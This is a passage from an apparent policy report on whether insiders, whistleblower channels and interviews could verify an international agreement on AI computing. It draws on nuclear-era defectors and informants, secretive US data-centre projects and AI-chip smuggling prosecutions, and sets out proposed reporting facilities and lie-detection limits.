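Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, each passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was good enough for Soviet scientists to copy the design for their first test in 1949. Joseph Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project well before Harry Truman, who received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in a British prison. The American government never prosecuted Hall.

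But Germany and Japan, which were at war with the United States, learned almost nothing useful. The Soviet Union learned more because it had sympathisers, some of whom volunteered. The size of the workforce can't explain the difference, since it was the same for all three countries.

For an agreement on computing between two powers, it may be enough for one side's spies to discover a violation, because that side can then confront the violator or respond in kind. Such a discovery is less useful if other states have to be persuaded, because publishing the evidence may expose the person who supplied it. A government that learns of a violation can also decide that it is a bad time to raise it, as Britain and the United States did.

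### Two defectors from Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared nuclear site in the 1980s. They missed a secret weapons programme with several thousand staff, parts of which were close to the buildings they visited. Foreign intelligence also missed most of the sites. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20.

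After the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described a network of plants that used electromagnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used the same method in the 1940s and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts had thought to look for it. With his information, they knew what to look for in satellite photographs, and in June 1991 inspectors found a convoy carrying the equipment away. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. The secret had lasted about ten years. The engineer talked only after he had reached American forces, and little is publicly known about what became of him.

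This is about the best example of an insider's report working with other methods, but it also needed a military defeat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the UN Security Council gave the inspectors powers well beyond the IAEA's usual ones.

Hussein Kamel, who defected in August 1995, was far more senior. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. He deserves only part of the credit writers often give him for exposing Iraq's biological weapons. UN inspectors had already traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, much more than Iraq's hospitals could use, and on 1 July the government had admitted to producing biological agents. It still denied putting them into weapons. When Kamel fled to Jordan, the government panicked about what he would say. It admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads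 with the agents, and took the inspectors to a farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents, which it blamed Kamel for hiding.

Much of the benefit therefore came before Kamel had told the inspectors anything. Baker cites a report that Iran similarly declared its enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009 only because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about it. So an insider who disappears may be useful even if he knows little, as long as the government isn't sure how much he knows.

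Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. This was essentially true, but his statement did not become public until early 2003. By then, American officials had cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them at a site near Baghdad. American officials gave him the code name Curveball. The Germans would not let them question him properly, but passed on enough information for almost 100 intelligence reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

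Curveball made up his story about Iraq's mobile laboratories, but he had worked at the site and could describe it convincingly. Mobile laboratories were also plausible, since inspectors had found so many of Iraq's fixed ones. A second source seemed to confirm his story, but American military intelligence had already marked that man as a fabricator and failed to withdraw his report. Satellite photographs showed a wall where Curveball said the trucks drove in and out, but some analysts decided that the wall must be temporary and meant to deceive.

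Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, describing an eyewitness who had seen an accident kill 12 people. Inspectors went to the site within days and found the wall and no sign of mobile laboratories. The invasion went ahead the following month. CIA officers did not question Curveball themselves until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to bring down Saddam's regime. Germany had given him asylum, and he suffered far less than Vanunu or Ossietzky, whose reports were true.

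The engineer of 1991 and Curveball would have looked very similar to an official reading their files. Each was a technically trained Iraqi describing a secret process that nobody else had seen, but inspectors found the equipment only in the engineer's case. Rotblat's suggestion that the authority investigate each informant's good faith would have helped, and several intelligence officers did doubt Curveball's reliability. But only a visit could show that the building he described didn't work as he said, and the governments that wanted to believe him did not wait to consider what the visit found.

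### Interviewing Iraq's scientists

The same crisis produced the most ambitious attempt so far to verify disarmament through interviews. Security Council Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, gave the UN inspectors and the IAEA the right to interview anyone in Iraq, at a place of their choosing and with no Iraqi official in the room. They could also take interviewees and their families abroad. In December, Iraq handed over a list of more than 500 scientists and technicians.

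Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, reported that by 27 January 2003 his team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All of them refused to talk without an Iraqi official present or wanted to meet at the government's own monitoring office. Three accepted the inspectors' terms in early February, just before Blix arrived for talks, and he called those interviews informative. By 7 March the inspectors had made 38 requests and held 10 interviews on those terms, 7 of them in the previous week. They left Iraq on 18 March, two days before the war, without having interviewed anyone abroad.

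The numbers closely follow the political pressure. Scientists became willing to be interviewed privately when their government wanted to look cooperative, so an interview could be formally private and still take place with the government's permission. Some asked to tape the conversation, probably so they could prove afterwards that they had said nothing wrong. Blix doubted that private interviews in Iraq could be free of undue influence. Holding them abroad would have avoided the microphones, but a scientist with parents, brothers and cousins in Iraq could not bring them all. Blix was also unwilling to take anyone out of the country against their will or to run what he called a defection agency.

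The interviews were still of some use. The IAEA was investigating why Iraq had bought thousands of aluminium tubes, which the American government said were for uranium centrifuges. It compared what Iraqi engineers said with design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings, and correctly concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The comparison worked because the engineers were explaining a real project that had left a long paper trail, and people inventing a project would have had trouble making their story match the records.

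Iraqi scientists who said there were no weapons had a harder time being believed. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, so most of these denials were true. But a frightened scientist with something to hide would have said the same, and the inspectors' governments mostly took the refusals as a sign of guilt.

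Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, buried key parts and a set of drawings in his Baghdad garden on official orders. They stayed there for about 12 years, and the inspectors never found them. Obeidi handed them to the Americans only after Saddam's government had fallen. A few parts in a barrel were far from a weapons programme, but this is one of the few cases in which only a handful of people knew, and neither interviews nor defectors revealed the secret.

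### Who found Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. This is probably the most famous case of dissidents exposing a weapons programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) credited the group with revealing both sites.

The nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis disputes this in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded. The post relies on reporting from December 2002 by the journalist Mark Hibbs. According to Hibbs's sources, American analysts had been studying both sites for about a year, using satellite images and records of Iran's purchases. By mid-2002 they had given the IAEA the exact coordinates, and the agency had assigned staff to study commercial satellite photographs. *The International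 Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) also reports an American briefing nearly three months before the press conference.

The exiles also got an important detail wrong when they described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Lewis (2007) notes in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that Corey Hinderstein, an analyst at an American research institute, was the first person to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant, in December of that year. A group with a good source inside Natanz ought to have known what the plant was for, so the mistake fits Lewis's theory that the exiles were repeating leaked intelligence.

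It is unclear who leaked the evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran, 2002-05* says it is widely believed that Israeli intelligence passed it to the exiles. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran, although Lewis points out that Negroponte did not hold that job in 2002. Both accounts could be true, since an Iranian source could have told a foreign intelligence service, which then told the exiles.

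On the available evidence, Lewis is probably right that American intelligence knew about Natanz first, and Baker also finds the argument compelling. A human source may still have helped. Arms Control Wonk cites the journalist Ron Suskind's report that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and left him in place to identify its customers, which included Iran. If Tinner's information helped, the insider was a supplier who may never have visited Natanz.

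Publicity mattered even if the exiles had only second-hand information. Gerami and Goldschmidt write that several governments had been briefing the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but its inspectors could not verify anything unless Iran let them in. The press conference led to one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history. The agency's board then took more than two years to formally declare that Iran had broken its obligations.

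Being right once also gave the exiles more credibility than they deserved. In 2004 they said that Iran was aiming to have a bomb by mid-2005, two years earlier than even Israel's estimate, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but no Iranian bomb appeared.

There is no reliable figure for how many Iranians knew about Natanz, and nobody has publicly identified an original source there. Iran punishes people it accuses of being sources. Alhurra's *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Iran executed Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist it accused of passing information on Natanz and Fordow to Israel and of helping Israel kill a colleague during the war of June 2025. State television broadcast what it said was his confession, which is poor evidence of what he did.

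Even an intelligence service as well informed about Iran as Israel's can miss a hidden site. From 2009 Iran kept undeclared nuclear material and equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad that it passed off as a carpet factory. According to Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025), Israeli intelligence knew nothing about the warehouse until its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The warehouse looked like any other, whereas building Natanz involved digging two enormous holes in the desert. Anyone hiding chips would presumably choose an ordinary-looking building.

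### Secrets missing from the record

Baker has tried to tally the ways inspectors found undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be such sites in Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the last three, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and the tip about Syria's reactor came after Israel had bombed the site. The agency's routine checks did not start the investigation in any of the four states. They also missed secret work in Libya, Yugoslavia and South Korea.

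This supports the view that inspectors depend on outside information to find undeclared sites. It is weaker evidence about how much of that information comes from people, because intelligence agencies combine reports from spies with satellite images and trade records, and rarely explain which came first. Even for Natanz, the best-known case, the order is disputed and hard to work out.

A bigger problem is that the count includes only programmes that somebody found. Four discoveries could come from a total of five programmes or forty. Baker acknowledges this and gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. States build nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, so they want others to know when they succeed, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did.

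South Africa is a worrying example of the second reason. It built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s with a few hundred workers at a time, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, but no insider told the public that the bombs existed before President F. W. de Klerk did so in 1993. If he had kept quiet, South Africa might now be listed among the states that considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it.

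Baker's first reason applies poorly to computing. A state that secretly trains an AI system in breach of an agreement can use it for research or cyberattacks without telling anyone, and announcing it would mainly invite retaliation. An owner who secretly runs digital minds has even less to gain from publicity. Hidden computing projects might therefore stay hidden more often than nuclear ones, although this is a guess based on incentives, with no cases to test it against. Scher also expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves few other physical traces.

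The known cases are a poor guide to small projects. Nearly all of them involved hundreds or thousands of people, and in the smallest group whose size is reliably known, the 150 people in Dimona's plutonium plant, only one spoke publicly in 20 years. Disclosure was also slow. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes ran for 10 to 15 years before an insider revealed them, which was soon enough to matter because building an arsenal takes that long. Meta needed only about 11 weeks to train its largest Llama 3 model. A data centre would have to stay secret for longer than that because it must first be built, but an insider who comes forward after ten years would almost certainly be too late.

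## How well have people exposed undisclosed computing so far?

Nobody has yet had to search for a data centre that breaks an international agreement. But residents and reporters in the United States have uncovered large data centres that companies were keeping quiet, and residents often did so before construction began. Investigators have also spent several years chasing AI chips smuggled to China, but smugglers probably moved hundreds of thousands of them before prosecutors charged the biggest suspects.

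### Secrecy agreements and shell companies

American companies often plan data centres in secret for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), secrecy can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies and make towns compete with each other. The developer asks landowners and officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to share what they learn. A shell company with an unfamiliar name then negotiates the deal and applies for the permits.

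In *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, Kainz (2025) reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states for NBC News. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. Many of the NDAs required officials to release as few records as the law allowed, and to warn the company before releasing any so that it could object.

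Officials in Pima County, Arizona, had signed an NDA about Project Blue, a data centre near Tucson. One county supervisor didn't know the agreement covered him until a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it by talking to a newspaper. Someone leaked the project to a local news site, and a records request produced a one-page county memo naming Amazon Web Services as the company behind it. Residents calculated that the site would use more energy than all the homes in Tucson combined, and the city council rejected the project.

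Reporters linked a data centre project in Piqua, Ohio, to Meta without a leak. The city had approved a tax break for a company called J5 LLC, and an NDA prevented officials from saying who owned it. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 to Meta through a Nevada corporate filing that gave a building at Meta's headquarters as J5's address. The reporters then checked all 78 companies that listed one of J5's signatories as an officer. Six had links to data centres, and four of those were confirmed Meta fronts. Meta did not respond to questions.

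Other companies kept their secrets for longer. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who wouldn't give his own name offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres on behalf of a "Fortune 100 company". The farmer refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers signed contracts. Officials turned down records requests from a resident and NBC, because Kentucky law exempts papers about where a business might locate. However, a power cooperative's records showed that a new customer wanted 2.2 gigawatts for a data centre by 2031, enough for more than a million H100s. The public still didn't know which company was behind the project when NBC published its investigation.

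Residents of Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, learned even less. They heard rumours in late 2025, but officials told them the details were confidential. The local development board approved a 300-megawatt data centre on 23 April 2026 with little discussion, and the state announced it in May, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The first NDAs dated from December 2024. At least five state senators and every board member had signed one, yet residents could not find out what was planned in time to stop it.

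Residents can be persistent. Courier Texas describes a man who searched for months and then drove 100 miles to a town hall meeting about a different project. There, he got the developer's chief executive to confirm that the company was considering a data centre near his home.

These companies were not trying very hard to hide their projects, though. They needed land, power and tax breaks from public bodies, and most expected to announce their projects eventually, so the secret only had to last until the approvals came through. An official who breaks an NDA risks a lawsuit rather than a long prison sentence like Vanunu's. The residents also had their own reasons to investigate, such as noise, water and electricity bills. They might have been much less interested in a converted factory that bothered nobody.

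Residents usually didn't know the owner's name, but that matters less to a verifier than whether a data centre exists. Developers can also hide that a project is a data centre, at least for a while. In Farmington, Minnesota, planning had gone on for six months before residents knew what the project was, though they would almost certainly have noticed the construction.

### The Memphis turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began building a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, in the spring of 2024. Officials had signed NDAs there too, and according to the campaign group Public Citizen, residents learned of the project only weeks before it started operating. The local grid needed upgrading, so xAI brought in 35 gas turbines without air permits.

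In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines, which it said would be permanent. That April the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that the images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. The application wasn't necessarily false, since it covered only the turbines xAI meant to keep, but anyone relying on it would have missed more than half of the turbines on the site.

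The images did little to change xAI's conduct. A lawyer for the group says in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* that it had hoped the county health department would step in, but that the department never did. xAI later received a permit for 15 turbines. It then set up more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, and journalists used a thermal drone to show that these were running too. In 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over 27 turbines there that it said had no air permit, according to *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

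This case is encouraging for verification because the law centre needed neither an informant inside the company nor a right to enter the site. But it was checking a facility it already knew about, and the turbines stood outdoors in a country where private groups may fly over a company's property. A government hiding its own project could close the airspace.

### Permits and other paperwork

Air permits are among the best sources of information about data centres whose owners disclose little. Almost every data centre has backup diesel generators, and American owners normally need a permit for them because they pollute. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to how much power the computers will use. Applications may also include the address, the owner and the number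 of buildings planned.

The research group Epoch AI combines such permits with company statements, news reports, and satellite and aerial images. Its *Methodology* gives an example from Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres somewhere in the county, looked for freshly cleared land in satellite images, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

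Paperwork can reveal what a company intends to build before there is anything to photograph, and sometimes who the company is. It is a less reliable guide to what happens afterwards, because plans change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official information with images of xAI's Memphis site and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. It found discrepancies and concluded that nobody should rely only on permits, construction timelines or company announcements.

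Although Epoch AI is a small group with no legal powers, its coverage has grown quickly. When it launched its database in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

However, it is weak evidence about hidden sites. Epoch AI finds many data centres because their owners announce them, and Musk has posted about his several times. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten thought someone might hide, draws only about 10 megawatts. Even after finding a building, researchers often can't tell who is renting the chips inside.

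Permits are a bigger problem for a company hiding a project from its own government than for a government hiding one from its rivals. A company that applies for a permit leaves a record, and one that builds without a permit gives the authorities a reason to investigate, whereas a government can keep the permit secret. Epoch AI finds that the publication of permits already varies between American localities, and even more between countries.

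### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers who evade these rules are a better test than the data centre developers, because they are breaking the law and never intend to announce it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

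Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total number at each of these points. For the first estimate, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. It reduced the total from those cases to allow for mistaken or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an amount for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first, where the evidence is more specific.

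| | H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from exports | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Estimate from sales in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Documented allegations | 282,000 | |

The documented cases come to about 43% of the combined estimate, but this can't be read as the share of smuggling that investigators catch, because the export estimate already assumes a value for that share. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The sales estimate doesn't use that guess, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring. But the sales estimate depends on journalists' counts of sellers, which leave out sellers who don't want to be found.

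Two of the 12 documented smuggling cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the total computing power. The other ten add up to less than 30,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators and reporters had missed the two largest cases, the known amount of smuggling would look minor, and Epoch AI's estimate would have been lower too.

The figure for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, comes from the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

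Sellers in China were much less secretive than the exporters, since selling these chips isn't illegal there. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. So plenty of people in the trade were willing to talk, and outsiders knew about it by mid-2024. Even so, Epoch AI thinks smuggling increased in 2025.

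CNAS puts much of the blame on weak enforcement. The likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. CNAS's recommendations included paying people for tips, which a Senate bill had already proposed.

### How the smuggling cases began

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that, on the men's instructions, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final customer. It then allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked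 boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Some insiders did become suspicious. According to the indictment summarised in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the customer would seem to have room for all the servers it was buying. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes charges that the defendants pressured compliance staff to approve shipments.

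The inspections were no more successful, and they suggest that an inspector who only counts servers can miss a lot. Prosecutors say the men set out thousands of dummy servers, some of them for an audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies, while the warehouse's security cameras filmed them.

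The prosecutors didn't mention a tip in their announcement or explain what started the investigation. This is weak evidence that there was no tip, because prosecutors often have good reason to protect an informant. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, quotes the attorney general saying in December 2026 that the inquiry had lasted more than a year. It therefore began by December 2025, possibly much earlier. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian customer long before the charges became public.

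Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors have not revealed whether he is cooperating. If he is, his evidence could help convict others and trace past shipments, but the servers had left long before his plea. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

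In December 2026, prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged a Chinese executive, Sam Shao, with financing servers for Megaspeed and helping to ship them to China. Epoch AI had counted Megaspeed's missing chips separately from the servers in that case. If some of the same servers are in both counts, the documented total of 282,000 is too high.

Another set of charges from March 2026 concerns a failed order. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three men tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. When one of them asked the seller to copy his two partners into an email, the seller replied that one partner's company was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chip maker tried but failed to confirm who the final user was, and the sale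 fell through, as did a second attempt in 2024.

Ordinary employees stopped that order by asking simple questions. But at Super Micro, if the charges are true, one of the people the compliance staff needed to stop was a member of the company's board. Staff in that position need someone outside the company to tell. Their colleagues may also be part of the scheme. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

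### Why neighbours did better

A data centre stays in one place for years, near people who may dislike it and can ask their council about it. A smuggled server passes through several countries in an unmarked box, and most of the people who know what is inside profit from it. Those harmed by the smuggling, such as the American government, are far from where the servers are handled.

If Epoch AI is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100-equivalents are in China, presumably in data centres with technicians and neighbours. Its evidence comes from exporters and sellers, not from people at those sites. Those people have little reason to speak up, since their country doesn't treat the chips as contraband and talking to foreigners about them could be dangerous.

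This might change if China joined an agreement that made such a site illegal under Chinese law. But if the Chinese government were behind the project, people living nearby would have no more reason to speak than they do now. The American disputes are a better guide to what would happen if a company tried to hide a data centre from a government that wanted to find it.

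## How would reporting, interviews and intelligence work under an agreement on computing?

An agreement would help people who know about a hidden site mainly by giving them an inspectorate to report to. Today a technician in a data centre full of smuggled chips has no such body to tell, just as Walter Kreiser had none when he learned of Germany's secret air force. Several researchers have worked out what an inspectorate for computing could offer such people, Baker and colleagues in the most detail.

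*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker et al. think each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully built. The other three layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Violators could probably get around all three of these technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year.

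Informants can also protect the technical layers. To defeat a monitoring device, a violator needs specialists to find its weaknesses or tamper with it, and any of them could report the attempt. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only about 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report what they know.

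### A building that everyone has to visit

Baker and colleagues think online channels for reporting violations may suit only people whom nobody is watching closely. Encryption scrambles a message while it travels between two devices, so anyone who intercepts it can't read it. But if the employer or the state has put spyware on the sender's computer, it can record the words as they are typed, before the computer encrypts them. A camera behind the desk can also film the screen. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, doesn't prevent either kind of surveillance.

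For the others, they propose a building near the workplace that the verifier physically secures. The agreement would require the inspected party to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits would last the same length of time, so nobody watching the door could tell who had stayed to talk. In Iraq, by contrast, the inspectors had to name the scientist they wanted to see, and the scientist had to agree, with the government watching, to be interviewed in private.

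Employees could help even if they didn't know that anyone had broken the agreement. The verifier would ask them to compare their employer's declarations with what they knew from their own work. For example, an engineer might read that a group of chips was idle in March but remember using it all month.

The declarations may contain trade secrets that the verifier isn't supposed to see. Baker and colleagues suggest a fairly simple way around this:

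- The inspected party loads the relevant files onto a personal computer. These might be training code, or records of how it divided its computing power between projects.
- The employee reads them while a representative of each side supervises from a position where neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
- The verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It uses the hash to check that the employee saw the same declarations that the inspected party made elsewhere.

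Both sides would agree beforehand on the small amount of information that employees could disclose, such as a general description of the violation and where to look for evidence. Nobody could take models, data or code with them. The two sides could also agree on which questions the verifier may ask, so that employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. But an employer who may ask what the inspector said could use the same conversation to find out what the employee said.

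Some companies have too many employees to send them all. Amazon's cloud business and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC each employ around 100,000 people, so the visits would have to concentrate on the most relevant staff. The inspected party might then leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. The verifier could look up visitors' publications and social media, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and compare the number of visitors with the usual number for such work. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

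A state would not send staff from a secret data centre to be interviewed, so the most useful interviewees would be people with ordinary jobs at declared companies, such as a salesman at a chiller manufacturer who remembers an unusual order, or a chip engineer whose former colleague has taken a job he can't discuss. If a state kept all such work inside its armed forces, few of these people would know anything that could reveal it.

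Equal visits also can't keep a source anonymous if very few people know the secret. Suppose 500 people visit the building and inspectors go to a hidden site a week later. If only six of the 500 knew about the site, the government has six suspects. The verifier could delay the inspection, or look for other evidence that would explain how it found the site, but either would give the project more time.

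### Who would know what

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of people who would probably know about an undeclared facility. One column of the table uses their list, and the other two are inferences from what each job usually involves.

| Who | What they could report | Could they say what the chips are doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | Where the site is, how big it is, and its power and cooling | No |
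| Suppliers | What they delivered, and where, unless a front company took delivery | No |
| Staff who design and set up the computers | How many chips there are, of what type, and how they are connected | Roughly, because some layouts suit the training of large models |
| Maintenance and security staff | That the site is running, what breaks, and who comes and goes | Rarely |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Payments, contracts and front companies | Rarely |
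| AI researchers and engineers | The programs they work on, though perhaps not where the computers are | Yes, for their own part of the work |
| Officials and executives | What the project is for and who ordered it | In outline |
| Staff who get around other checks | How the owner diverted chips or tampered with monitoring devices | Sometimes |

If an agreement limits the number of chips, almost any of the witnesses in the table could expose a violation. If it governs the treatment of digital minds, most of them could show only that a building is worth inspecting. An engineer could say which programs run there, how many copies are running and what the owner does to them, but perhaps not whether the programs have experiences. Witnesses would be more useful if the law forbade something they could observe, such as running more than a set number of copies of one kind of program without a licence.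 However, such a law would cover some programs that don't matter morally and miss others that do.

A careful owner would keep the researchers and the electricians apart. Researchers can use the computers remotely without learning where the machines are, while electricians may know the address but nothing about the work. A verifier might then need a witness from each group to prove that someone was mistreating digital minds at a particular site, and finding both is less likely than finding one from either group.

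### Interviews

Unlike a whistleblower, someone in an interview may reveal a violation by accident. For instance, they might claim to have spent two years on weather forecasting but be unable to explain how it works. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions, like those for whistleblowers, so the same visits could be used for both interviews and whistleblowing.

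The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors interview staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. The state can object to questions it considers irrelevant, and if the head of the inspection team insists on one, the team has to submit it in writing. Inspectors can learn how a plant works from these interviews, but a frightened employee has no chance to speak freely.

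The proposals for AI differ on who should be present at interviews. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held somewhere neutral, with guarantees of safety. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would interview people who had worked on the kinds of AI research it restricts, and the researcher's own state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This oversight makes sense because a rival intelligence service might use an hour alone with a leading AI researcher to recruit or threaten them. But if the overseer can hear the answers, the interview has the same weakness as one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A possible compromise would be to let the overseer watch through a window but not listen.

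There are few enough researchers to make this practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to advancing the frontier. Their proposed treaty would also let inspectors monitor where such people work, much like Rotblat's register of scientists, and station auditors inside the riskiest organisations. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Founded in 1994, it tried to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

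### Lie detectors

Interviews would be far more useful if inspectors could tell who was lying. The best-known tool for this is the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and similar reactions while someone answers questions. The most thorough assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which focused on screening staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It found the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

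The polygraph did best when examiners asked about a specific event and the people they tested had no training in beating it. In those conditions it detected lies much better than chance, though far from perfectly. General screening is almost certainly less accurate, because examiners don't know what someone might be hiding and have to ask vague questions that honest people can interpret in different ways. People can also deliberately alter all the reactions the machine measures, and a state with a secret project could train its staff to do so.

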